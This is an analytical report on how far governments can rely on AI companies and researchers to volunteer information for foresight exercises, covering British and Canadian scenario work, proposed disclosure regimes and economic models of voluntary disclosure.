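# Limits of voluntary information sharing by AI companies and researchers in government foresight exercises

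## What governments ask AI companies and researchers to tell them

A foresight exercise is a government effort to explore possible futures and prepare for them. British public bodies have run such exercises on food, ageing and net zero, and governments now run them on artificial intelligence (AI) too. In *AI's potential futures*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, urges its members to invest more in this work, partly because some trends become hard or impossible to reverse once under way.

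AI is a difficult subject for foresight because a handful of companies hold many of the relevant facts. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, know how their unreleased models perform and how much computing power the next one will use, but officials mostly do not. Governments have narrowed this information asymmetry largely by asking companies and researchers, who have largely decided for themselves how much to disclose.

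### The main kinds of exercise

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for civil servants from the UK Government Office for Science, distinguishes foresight from forecasting. Forecasting projects past trends forward and assumes that the underlying system will keep working as before, while foresight allows the system itself to change. Information about AI capabilities is therefore more useful in foresight for showing participants what they should treat as possible than for giving them numbers to extrapolate.

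In scenario planning, a team writes several contrasting accounts of the world at a future date and tests policies against each. The classic version takes two critical uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, and combines them into four scenarios. British officials have used scenarios for AI. Scenario writers need to know which capabilities could plausibly arrive in the period and which remain in doubt. If a developer already has a working version of a capability that the team treats as one of the two uncertainties, half of the scenarios are already ruled out.

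A Delphi survey gathers expert opinion through several rounds of anonymous questionnaires. The Government Office for Science suggests a panel of 12 to 16 people. Each member proposes about ten issues, picks the ten most important from the pooled list, and then scores the leading ones out of ten. On AI, the quality of the answers depends on whether any panellist has seen the newest systems, and readers can't tell which answers came from those who had because the responses are anonymous. The process ideally takes three to six months, so a developer could release a new model before it ends.

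Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change. The manual recommends using interviews, other published scans, academic literature, trade journals, newspaper headlines, and leading researchers' blogs and social media posts. All but the interviews are public, so a scan will tend to miss whatever developers have kept to themselves.

In simulation games, people take on roles and make decisions as a scenario unfolds. The games work especially well when players take roles far from their own jobs, such as when officials play businesses. The organisers of a game about AI have to decide in advance what the systems can do at each stage, and the players need some idea of how a real company would respond.

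### What there is to tell

A government can check some of what a company reports and has to take the rest on trust. Economists call a statement verifiable disclosure if the recipient can check it, which means the sender can stay silent but risks being caught if it lies. Cheap talk is a statement that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. Most information about AI falls somewhere between the two. The list below runs roughly from most to least checkable, though an item's position can change with how much access a government has.

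| Information | What a government could check it against |
|---|---|
| Test results | Its own rerun of the tests, if it can use the model |
| Computing power used in training | Chip numbers, the size of the cluster, cloud providers' records |
| Training dates | Activity at the cluster, and the release that follows |
| Performance of unreleased models | Company test records, or its own tests if the company grants access |
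| Internal deployment (a company's own use of a model, often before or without public release) | Company logs and staff accounts, with little visible from outside |
| Research plans | Later events, though plans also change for honest reasons |
| Staff beliefs about what comes next | Nothing at the time; later events show accuracy but not sincerity |

The most detailed list of what companies could share early comes from the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks across the life of a model, including before and during training as appropriate. They also promised to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details too sensitive to publish. Belfield asked what that could mean before a training run begins, and proposed eight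 items:

- the expected start and end dates of training;
- the expected computing power, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic);
- a description of the training data, such as whether it includes biological sequences and how the company guards against tampering;
- the expected capability level, and whether it comes near any risk threshold;
- how the company will monitor capabilities and risks during training;
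- the location, owner, energy source and capacity of the computing cluster;
- physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

Officials can check several of these items against one another. If a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, trains a model for 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds), it can perform at most about 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A company that reported 10²⁸ would be claiming more than its hardware could do, and a report of 10²⁵ would imply that about 99 per cent of the cluster's capacity went unused. Belfield extends the same reasoning to capability. Scaling laws, the observed regularities linking computing power and data to performance, suggest how training time, computing power, data and expected capability should fit together. If they do not, officials have grounds for further questions.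 The check is limited because a company could understate all four consistently, and because better algorithms or data can yield more capability than the computing power would suggest.

Belfield argues that the paperwork would be a small burden, because companies already hold all this information when they plan a run. The larger obstacle is what a firm loses by revealing it. Training dates can give away a release schedule, and computing power gives a rough idea of costs. A description of the data may expose an advantage over rivals or, as critics of the companies allege, supply evidence for copyright lawsuits. Naming outside testers does little harm, since companies usually publish the names later anyway. For the sensitive items, Belfield proposes publishing a limited version and giving the full one to the home government.

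All eight items concern a single training run. They don't cover what a company does internally with a finished model, which can go on for some time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites the language model Gopher, which DeepMind announced in December 2021, although its documentation suggests that it existed a year earlier. Developers also use models internally before wide release, and may never intend to release some of them widely, according to the same paper. By October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed making companies disclose one kind of internal use, the use of AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

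### The channels

Workshops suit judgement and argument because participants can explain why they expect a capability soon, and others can challenge them on the spot. They are poorly suited to sharing confidential information, particularly when competitors are present. Belfield notes that companies may raise competition concerns if they share commercially sensitive facts privately with one another, but should not if they share them with a government.

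In a private briefing, companies and researchers can share unreleased results, research plans or frank worries without rivals present. The Government Office for Science recommends a related format, the hour-long interview under the Chatham House rule, which lets officials quote an interviewee without naming them. Confidentiality makes it easier to speak candidly, but the claims are harder to check because no outside expert sees them. The government must also keep the information secret. Anderljung and colleagues advise officials to collect only what they clearly need and to show it to few people.

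Consultation responses are written answers to a government's published questions. Governments commonly use them when developing standards, and consultations also reach academics and small organisations that officials would not think to invite. The responses suit policy positions and evidence on set questions better than news of an unreleased model, because respondents often expect their answers to be published and address only what the government asked.

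Anyone can examine claims published in research papers or in the technical documents that accompany a release, but competitors can read them too. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study of how the British government could monitor the technology, gives the example of OpenAI's report on its model GPT-4, in which OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training computation and data, citing competition and safety. The research group Epoch maintains a public database of notable models and estimates some missing figures, but the Ada Lovelace Institute observes that a database that depends on published material is retrospective and misses unreleased models.

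Pre-release access, in which a government body tests a model before customers or the public can use it, is the only one of these channels that lets officials produce evidence themselves. In the United States, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 called for a framework for such access. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, developers may consult the government about a model still under development and may give it access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. What testers learn in that time depends on elicitation, which means using better tools or instructions to draw out a model's best performance. The public learns even less than the testers, and although the White House finalised the framework in August, it had not published it by September, when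 CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### What counts as voluntary

Voluntary information sharing means giving a government information that no law or binding order requires, even if there is political or commercial pressure to provide it. If a law or binding order does require the information, providing it is compulsory reporting.

By that standard, the American framework is voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that developers may provide early access but do not have to. A note from another firm, Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause stating that the section should not be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ropes & Gray (2026) is more guarded, describing the order as voluntary in form and drawing attention to the mechanisms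 it creates, including classified benchmarks under the National Security Agency.

Events that month called the word into question. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the security concerns, but a senior official told Fox Business that the company's reaction to the government's concerns had led to the controls, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

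Less than two weeks later, Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, relayed a *New York Times* report that officials had been emailing Meta to press it to join the review arrangement. Meta was the only major American developer still outside it. Meta replied that it hoped to sign soon (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Meta may or may not have had Anthropic's experience in mind, but any company in its position could see that the government had other ways to apply pressure.

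A Meta signature under those conditions would still count as voluntary, because no law required one. An order to hand over a model by a fixed date would have been compulsory. This distinction matters even under heavy pressure, because pressure mainly affects whether a company joins. A reluctant signatory still has considerable choice over what to share beyond the agreed minimum, and its signature is weak evidence of candour. The same applies to promises with deadlines. In December 2026 six companies, including Meta and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

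### The foresight gap

In 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone made an early, concrete proposal for AI developers to give the British government regular information, beyond occasional conversations, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. They wrote that the government could not see advances in AI capabilities coming, and so made policy in a hurry after each major release. They called this the foresight gap and expected it to widen, because developers were publishing less and because more safety testing before release, though welcome, could lengthen the time between building a capability and announcing it.

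To remedy this, they proposed a voluntary pilot scheme in which developers would send reports on their training runs to the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. The scheme would cover only models above some level of computing power or general capability. One part of each report would describe the model's capabilities. It would list the model's intended uses, its scores on the relevant benchmarks (standard tests), and every evaluation the company had run, including tests for dangerous abilities such as cyberattack or weapon design. It would also describe the size of the testing effort and who took part. The other part would cover computing, giving the number of operations, the training time, the number, type and location of the chips, and how the company had networked them.

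Companies would send increasingly complete versions before training, during training, before deployment and after deployment. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted at least a month's notice before training and another month's before deployment.

That same week, three leading developers had promised the British government early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone welcomed the promise but gave three reasons why it could not replace the reports. A company's report would probably include results from tests that the government lacked the staff or skill to run. It would contain facts that nobody can learn by using a model, such as how much computing power went into it. It would also arrive earlier, in part before the model existed. This timing matters most for foresight, because a month with a finished model helps officials prepare for its release, but a scenario team looking several years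 ahead learns more from what developers are about to train. The American order of 2026, with its 30 days before release, mostly helps officials prepare for releases, although its provision for consultation on models under development covers a slightly earlier stage.

Mulani and Whittlestone kept the scheme voluntary because they worried that mandatory or duplicate requests might reduce the amount and quality of what companies shared, and that a company might avoid running a test if it would have to report a bad result. They suggested giving companies assurances about how officials could use the information, and possibly protection from legal liability. They also thought a small, secure unit would be unlikely to leak. These judgements were informed by interviews with policy researchers, officials and staff at frontier developers, not by a trial of the scheme. The same year, the Ada Lovelace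 Institute also saw a role for voluntary disclosure, with regulators offering guidance in return for advance warning, but it wanted the option of a statutory duty if companies did not share the information.

### Where information is lost

Information about an AI capability can fail to reach a government scenario in four ways. The company may not know about the capability, may not disclose it, or may disclose only selected details, and officials may misunderstand what the company tells them. These problems need different remedies. A legal duty to report can make a company disclose what it knows, but it cannot supply knowledge the company lacks or help officials understand the answer.

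Even a company that keeps nothing secret cannot tell a government everything about its models, because it does not fully understand them. Anderljung and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, and Belfield concedes that even well-resourced developers cannot perfectly predict the results of a training run. Before training, a company can therefore only forecast what a model will be able to do, and its later reports cover only what it thought to test.

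The most familiar gap in voluntary sharing is information that companies withhold. An economic result called unravelling gives a reason to expect less withholding, because recipients treat silence as bad news and so nearly everyone discloses. OpenAI nevertheless withheld details about the model in its GPT-4 report and openly gave its reasons, which suggests that the theory's conditions do not always hold.

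Selective statements can mislead even when they are all true. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that some companies advertise their results on public leaderboards but do not publish such results consistently. An official who collects the published scores therefore sees only the results that companies chose to release. The Institute warned more generally that commercial interests could skew the government's view of the industry.

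Governments can misread even a full and truthful report. A high benchmark score may mean that a model has a general skill, or only that the test questions were in its training data. The European Commission's monitoring project, AI Watch, concluded that benchmarks and competitions alone do not give policymakers an adequate basis for judging what AI systems can do now or will do later. Mulani and Whittlestone's plan assigned two subject-matter experts and a policy manager to receive the reports, which is a small staff for interpreting information from several frontier developers at once.

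## Who contributes to government foresight exercises on AI

Britain has published detailed records of two rounds of AI foresight, in 2023 and 2026. Officials described their method, cited their evidence and named many of the contributors, so an outsider can partly reconstruct where the government's picture of AI capabilities came from.

The Government Office for Science ran the first round from April to September 2023, ahead of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. Its *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) drew on over 50 experts. The team consulted over 70 people from industry, academia and government for that paper and *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which gives a fuller account of the paper's scenarios. The second round produced *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update published on 15 June.

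### How the British scenarios took shape

In 2023 the team began with desk research and expert workshops, which produced 27 specific questions about the future of AI. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties, meaning important factors with uncertain outcomes: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. The capability group included questions about autonomy, self-improvement and understanding of the physical world.

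The team then turned each uncertainty into an axis with two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. The five axes gave 32 possible combinations. Using a technique called general morphological analysis, the team compared every outcome with every other and discarded inconsistent combinations, which left 13. Experts voted on these, and the team wrote full narratives for the five that seemed most varied and interesting.

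Workshop participants influenced which capabilities counted as uncertain and where the ends of the capability axis lay. Their views on which outcomes fitted together shaped the shortlist. For example, the experts whom the Government Office for Science consulted thought high capability fitted best with tight control by large firms, weaker safety and less international cooperation. Reviewers later commented on drafts. Someone with inside knowledge of AI capabilities could have influenced the scenarios at any of these stages, but the published account does not show who took part in each stage or who voted for what.

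The team also tested the finished scenarios on 32 members of the public, who each attended two workshops. Their reactions showed officials the public's priorities, above all safety. The participants could hardly correct the account of what AI might do, because they were responding to material the organisers had given them.

For the 2026 update, the Government Office for Science kept the method and most of the framework. After comments from peer reviewers, it separated job losses from the broader uncertainty about adoption, bringing the total to six uncertainties. It also moved limits on data and computing power into the capability group. It rewrote the evidence from scratch and turned each axis into a five-point scale, where 1 is the lowest plausible outcome for 2030 and 5 is the highest. In the five new scenarios, AI progress slows, continues or takes off.

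The office hopes departments across government will use the update as a shared baseline, so a mistake on the capability axis could carry over into plans for health, defence and employment.

### The contributors by employer

The table counts everyone the office thanked by name, apart from its own staff and the project teams. It assigns people to a company if they worked for one, even if they also had a university post.

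| Exercise | People named | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks paper, 2023 | 50 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Scenarios, 2023 | 28 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Update, 2026 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Nine of the 50 people named in the Government Office for Science's risks paper, or 18 per cent, worked for frontier developers. Seven of the nine came from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, so officials probably learned most of what they heard from insiders from that one company. The seven included the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and the chief AGI scientist, Shane Legg. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks.) Two of the seven worked on policy. The one person from OpenAI worked in global affairs, and the one from Anthropic was a member of its technical staff who also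 taught at New York University. The paper lists Meta as one of the companies likely to build frontier models in the near future, but nobody from Meta appears in the acknowledgements.

All 28 external experts named in the scenarios report also appear in the list of 50. The larger total of over 70 therefore includes many people readers cannot identify, some of them presumably officials.

Legg was the only one of the 16 experts named in 2026 who worked for a frontier developer. The other two company employees worked for IBM and the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. Eight of the experts came from universities and five from think tanks and similar bodies. Five of the 16, including Legg, had also helped in 2023.

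The 2023 and 2026 lists cover different activities, so the drop from nine to one is not a like-for-like comparison. The 2023 lists combine workshop participants with advisers and reviewers, while the 2026 list covers only advisers and peer reviewers. For the 2026 workshops, the Government Office for Science named 13 government bodies but no individuals. The 2026 foreword credits experts from industry as well as government and academia, so other company staff may have taken part without being named. The lists show only that the public record of direct contributions from frontier developers was thin in 2023 outside Google DeepMind and thinner in 2026.

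### What a list of names leaves out

OpenAI is not on the list for the 2023 scenarios. The office may not have invited anyone from the company to that part of the work, OpenAI may have declined, or someone may have taken part and preferred to stay anonymous. Published lists in this field can omit such participants. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, held workshops on AI and global security that over 300 people attended, but its *Converging Risks* (2026) lists only those who consented to public acknowledgement.

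Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) published a fuller record of participation in *Governing rapid technological change*, which reports a think tank's two-round Delphi survey on European AI governance. They invited 203 experts, and 29 answered at least one round. Only two of the 22 first-round respondents and one of the 19 second-round respondents worked in industry, and the paper warns readers to bear this in mind when judging some of the answers. It does not break down the invitations by type of employer, so a reader cannot tell whether companies were less willing to respond than universities or simply received fewer invitations. A government could easily avoid this gap in its own exercises by publishing the numbers of invitations, refusals and participants for each type of employer.

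It is also hard to tell from attendance what someone contributed. The Government Office for Science thanked people in a single list for giving advice, attending workshops or commenting on drafts. A chief executive who sent a few remarks on a draft would be listed in the same way as a researcher who came to every session. Readers cannot tell whether company staff described unreleased work, repeated what their employers had already published or talked mainly about regulation.

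The names in the acknowledgements may also understate what the government knew. The team for the 2026 update included a member of the AI Security Institute, the British body that tests advanced models, sometimes before their release. The institute also took part in the workshops. Its staff may have used test results they could not cite to shape the capability axis, or confidentiality may have kept them from using those results at all. Readers cannot tell from the acknowledgements which happened. If the staff did use the results, the government needed company experts less in 2026 than in 2023, when it had little testing capacity of its own.

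### Where the evidence on capabilities came from

The 2023 risks paper said that people inside frontier developers might know more about the timing and abilities of the next models, and that monitoring would remain difficult for anyone without access to models during development. The Government Office for Science observed that developers tended to run the most extensive evaluations of existing models, with limited peer review. Officials therefore relied on the companies for much of the evidence as well as for expert opinion about it.

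The paper also cast doubt on the experts' opinions, noting that many of those who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it and that companies needed to appear powerful to attract investment. It described these incentives as highly likely to affect what industry figures said in private as well as in public. A company may hide a capability from officials, but it may also exaggerate one, so a foresight team that corrects only for secrecy will overestimate what AI can do.

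The 2023 documents show in a few places what insiders probably added. Experts' estimates for the arrival of AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, and the Government Office for Science recorded that several people at frontier laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. According to the scenarios report, industry experts also expected the next models to use about ten times as much computing power in training. Officials want this kind of forward-looking information from developers, though the companies may already have disclosed it elsewhere.

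By 2026 the Government Office for Science could draw on much better public measurements of AI capabilities. The most prominent came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems on tasks and compares the results with how long people take on the same tasks. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in about half of its attempts. The office reported that the horizon for software tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It cautioned that the figure covers one kind of work at partial reliability and does not imply that AI systems can work as autonomously on other kinds.

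These figures imply much faster growth than the doubling time of about seven months cited in the update's own annex. An increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months is 180-fold, or about 7.5 doublings, roughly one every three months. At the annex's pace, the horizon would have reached only about 40 minutes by February 2026.

The difference affects how the scenarios look. In the middle path, where progress continues, AI systems can by 2030 complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. If a working month is 160 hours, the horizon would reach that length in early 2027 at the faster pace and in spring 2028 at the slower one. This calculation is crude because it relies on two data points, and completing half of such tasks is far from completing them reliably. The office also stressed that its scenarios did not simply extrapolate from one benchmark. Still, anyone could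 have noticed the discrepancy from public figures, and more disclosure by companies would not have removed the need to decide which trend to believe.

Companies also contributed through their publications. The update's reference list contains eleven items from Anthropic and five from OpenAI, including product announcements, safety research and reports of misuse. Neither company had an employee among the 16 named experts. Much of the office's evidence therefore came from material that companies had chosen to release, and there is no sign that the office could ask for the results they had left out.

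The evidence is weakest on the use of AI to develop better AI, which drives the fastest of the three paths. The Government Office for Science wrote that frontier developers already use AI to speed up important parts of their research. As evidence, it cited a post on X, an Amazon announcement, a website that tracks model performance, and news reports of remarks by the chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft. An executive's remark about how much code AI writes is weak evidence, since outsiders cannot check it. The office also cited a paper on the subject by the AI Security Institute. Most of the facts that would settle the matter, such as how much faster a laboratory's experiments now go, are in company records.

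### Testing the capability axis

Each exercise had to decide what the least impressive plausible AI of 2030 would look like. The two answers were quite different.

| Exercise | Lowest outcome for 2030 | Highest outcome for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Generative AI improves gradually; systems respond to prompts under human oversight and cannot improve themselves | An early form of AGI acts without human input, sets its own goals and improves itself |
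| 2026 | AI automates many digital tasks and supports discoveries, but struggles with long, open-ended work and cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities and produces breakthrough insights |

AI exceeded the 2023 minimum in under three years. By June 2026, the Government Office for Science was describing systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little human intervention, which is more than answering prompts. It raised the minimum, noting that even a score of 1 meant AI substantially more capable than the systems available at the time.

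The 2023 exercise had far more named contributors from frontier developers than the 2026 one, yet the minimum it set soon looked too low. The Government Office for Science deliberately chose extreme ends, described them as unrealistically binary, and wanted scenarios that stretched policymakers' assumptions, so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast. Insiders may also have been unsure, as their mixed forecasting record suggests. Either way, inviting more company staff does not guarantee a better axis.

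A harder test of the 2026 minimum came within four months and concerned 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The task is to determine whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that a set of conditions is satisfied, where each condition involves up to three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Known methods were faster, but their running time still grew exponentially, and many researchers assumed that this was unavoidable. The expression 2^o(n) describes a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. If the exponent were the square root of *n*, for example, a problem with 100 variables would need about 2¹⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

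*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the long-standing conjecture that no such algorithm exists. Anthropic reported that one of its internal Claude models had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. In the lowest outcome on the British axis, AI still cannot drive breakthroughs autonomously in 2030. By an ordinary reading of those words, an AI system had already done so in 2026.

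The office could defend its wording by arguing that driving breakthroughs might mean producing them regularly and in many sciences, which a single algorithm does not establish. Mathematical work is also easier to check than most research, and the office expected AI to be strongest where answers are easy to check. Yet it mentioned mathematics as an area of clear AI superiority only in the middle path, not the slow one. The minimum was supposed to lie well above the AI of June 2026, but it now needs at least some rewriting to lie above the AI of October.

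None of this shows that Anthropic or anyone else withheld information from the British government. The model may not have existed when the office finished its draft, or nobody may have known yet that it could do this. No public record shows that officials asked Anthropic about autonomous research, and it is unclear what the AI Security Institute knew. Showing that a company held something back would require evidence of what its models could do in the spring of 2026, what its staff had seen and what officials had asked them. The comparison shows only that a careful public account of capabilities quickly went out of date.

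The practical damage depends on how departments use the scenarios. Two of the five, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, give capability a score of 1. Much of their content concerns adoption, trade and the spread of freely downloadable models, and remains useful even if AI is more capable than that score implies. The Department of Health and Social Care set both aside when it adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It assumed high capability because its main question was how the health and care system would use advanced AI. As the Government Office for Science describes the case, the department did not need inside information to make this choice, which left its planning less exposed to an error at the low end of the capability axis.

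### Workshops without names

The Canadian government was worried about being surprised by AI well before it held a workshop on the subject. In May 2023 the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, warned in an intelligence assessment, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory*, that unexpected leaps in capability were likely and could lead to "moments of strategic surprise".

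On 26 March 2025, the same department and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa on AI and national security. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports that about 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and AI industry representatives. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what or who else attended. The report names neither the participants nor the companies represented.

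The organisers supplied much of the account of AI capabilities used in the exercise. Participants received a background paper in advance, and the published scenarios are adapted from it. The scenarios use three variables: how fast capabilities grow, how well people can control AI, and how many developers are at the frontier. For capabilities, the paper sets out five paths to 2030, from a stall at roughly today's level to AI that far surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks. These five paths are credited to the paper's own authors. Participants discussed the scenarios and could later comment on a draft of the report. The main conclusion was that governments should prepare for a full range of outcomes, including AGI or something beyond it within five years.

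Cass-Beggs and da Mota say that the executive summary draws on both the discussions and the background literature, so a reader can't tell how much of that conclusion came from people who had seen unreleased systems. An official would have good reason to take the warning more seriously if several developers' employees had said at the workshop that their own results pointed to AGI within five years. If the warning came mainly from the background paper, the workshop would add little to what was already public.

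Anonymity is meant to help people speak more freely. An employee can express a worry that contradicts the company's public position, and an intelligence official can speculate without appearing to announce government policy. This benefit is plausible, but a single workshop under a single rule offers no comparison that could confirm it. Any rivals and colleagues in the room still hear every remark, so anonymity should help more with opinions and doubts than with trade secrets.

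Non-attribution mostly disadvantages people who did not attend. Officials who attended can judge a speaker's knowledge and motives for themselves, but a department that reads the report a year later cannot. Officials can usually test claims about the future only once the time has come. Without attribution, nobody outside the exercise can then compare a company's predictions with what happened, so a speaker's reputation does not suffer if they exaggerated or concealed something.

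Organisers can recover some of the lost information by attributing views to groups. In 2023, the Government Office for Science distinguished the AGI estimates of people at frontier laboratories from those of other experts, without naming anyone. This works only when each group has enough members. In the second round of the survey by Ojanen and colleagues, a remark attributed to industry could have come from only one person.

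Other exercises publish less about their sources. *Foresight on AI* (2026), a set of scenarios from Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight organisation, describes its research as a literature review, work with government analysts and decision makers, and "extensive conversations with AI experts". This description does not distinguish experts who work for AI developers from professors who use only public models.

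The OECD publishes the names of the members of its Expert Group on AI Futures but presents the group's work largely as a collective product. The OECD's 2024 report, *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives*, draws on research and the group's insights to set out ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities. Readers can look up where members work, which helps them judge the group's balance, but it is much harder to trace a particular risk to someone with direct knowledge of it.

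Published names also show how much the exercises overlap. Francesca Rossi of IBM, a co-chair of the OECD group, is among the 16 experts named in the British update. Hamish Hobbs worked for the OECD's foresight unit when he contributed to the British risks paper in 2023, and for a think tank when he contributed again in 2026. He is also the lead author of an OECD paper on AI's possible paths to 2030, which both the British update and the Canadian report cite. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who co-wrote the Canadian report, used to run strategic foresight at the OECD. This overlap is not improper, since few people specialise in the subject. But officials should not treat similar conclusions from the British, Canadian and OECD exercises about what AI might do by 2030 as three independent confirmations.

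## What economic theory says about voluntary disclosure

Published records of foresight exercises show who took part, but almost nothing about what the participants withheld. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, usually by modeling a seller who knows how good a product is and a buyer who does not. These models help show when a government could rely on voluntary information sharing and what kind of error to expect when it can't, though they cannot measure how much AI companies withhold.

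### Unravelling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers can tell from its size that it holds at most 100 apples, and know that the seller has counted them. The seller can say nothing or make a vague claim but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six, buyers should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, they should expect an empty box. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

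The same argument applies to a government that wants to know how dangerous AI models are. Suppose that each company has one model, whose danger is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The company knows the number, can prove it for free, and wants the government's estimate to be as low as possible. If every company stayed silent, the government would estimate each model's danger at 50, the average. Companies with models below 50 would then do better to prove their numbers. That would leave only models between 50 and 100 undisclosed, so the government would raise its estimate for those to 75. Companies with models between 50 and 75 would then want to disclose too, raising the estimate for the rest to 87.5. This unravelling continues until the government assumes that any silent company's model has a danger of 100.

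In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for what he called games of persuasion, in which an interested party chooses which data to show a decision-maker. In one of his examples, a firm chooses what to tell its regulator. The regulator's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that the firm would withhold only very unfavourable facts. The firm's best reply is to disclose everything.

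Grossman concluded that a law requiring disclosure serves no useful purpose when disclosure is free, and he thought it could even cause harm. For example, American securities law obliges issuers of new stock to disclose every material fact, and issuers who fear lawsuits provide so much detail that buyers struggle to find what matters. Grossman urged extreme caution about his conclusion because it does not hold when disclosure is costly.

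In a footnote, Grossman allowed that a law might help in one more case. A house can have so many possible defects that a buyer doesn't know what to ask about, but the seller knows which defects it has. Officials who deal with AI companies are often in the buyer's position. They can ask for a model's score on an established cyberattack test, but they can't ask about an ability that nobody outside the company has thought of.

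The unravelling argument needs four conditions:

- everyone knows that the company has the information;
- the company can disclose it for free;
- the government can check what the company discloses;
- the government assumes the worst when the company stays silent.

Experiments are the best evidence on whether real readers are that sceptical. Theory can show what happens when any of the conditions fails.

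### Disclosure costs

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a disclosure cost to the model in 1983. In the AI example, suppose that proving its number hurts a company as much as a 10-point rise in the government's estimate, perhaps because rivals learn a trade secret in the process. The company then discloses only if its danger is more than 10 points below the estimate it would get by staying silent.

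A sceptical government works out which companies would stay silent and assigns each of them the group's true average. If companies between a cut-off *T* and 100 stay silent, their average is (*T* + 100)/2. A company exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so *T* + 10 = (*T* + 100)/2, which gives *T* = 80. Companies below 80 disclose, and the 20 per cent above it stay silent. The government estimates each silent company at 90.

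A trusting government assumes a company's danger is 50 whenever the company discloses nothing. Companies then disclose only if their danger is below 40, and the majority that stay silent actually average 70.

| | Sceptical government | Government that assumes 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that stay silent | Those above 80 (20 per cent) | Those above 40 (60 per cent) |
| Government's estimate for them | 90 | 50 |
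| Their true average | 90 | 70 |
| Average estimate for all companies | 50 | 38 |

The sceptical government is right on average, although it cannot tell a model at 82 from one at 99. The trusting government underestimates the whole industry by 12 points. It is wrong about the silent companies, and its trust also gives three times as many companies a reason to stay silent. A scenario team makes the same mistake if it hears nothing about a capability and assumes nothing unusual is happening.

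The share of companies that stay silent rises quickly with the cost of disclosure. If the government is sceptical, the cut-off is 100 minus twice the cost, so at a cost of 20 points 40 per cent of companies stay silent, and at 50 points no company gains by disclosing. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's general result that the higher the cost, the better the news must be before a firm reveals it. In later work, Verrecchia found that firms withhold less when their information is more precise, because hiding a precise figure hurts them more. Tests of AI models often give imprecise results, which weakens the pressure to publish them.

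Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching notes, that companies would be better off if they could all commit to silence. In the sceptical case, 80 per cent of companies give up 10 points each to disclose, an average of 8 points per company across the industry, yet the average estimate is still 50, the same as if nobody disclosed. Companies therefore have a shared interest in a norm of saying little, although those with the safest models would be tempted to break it.

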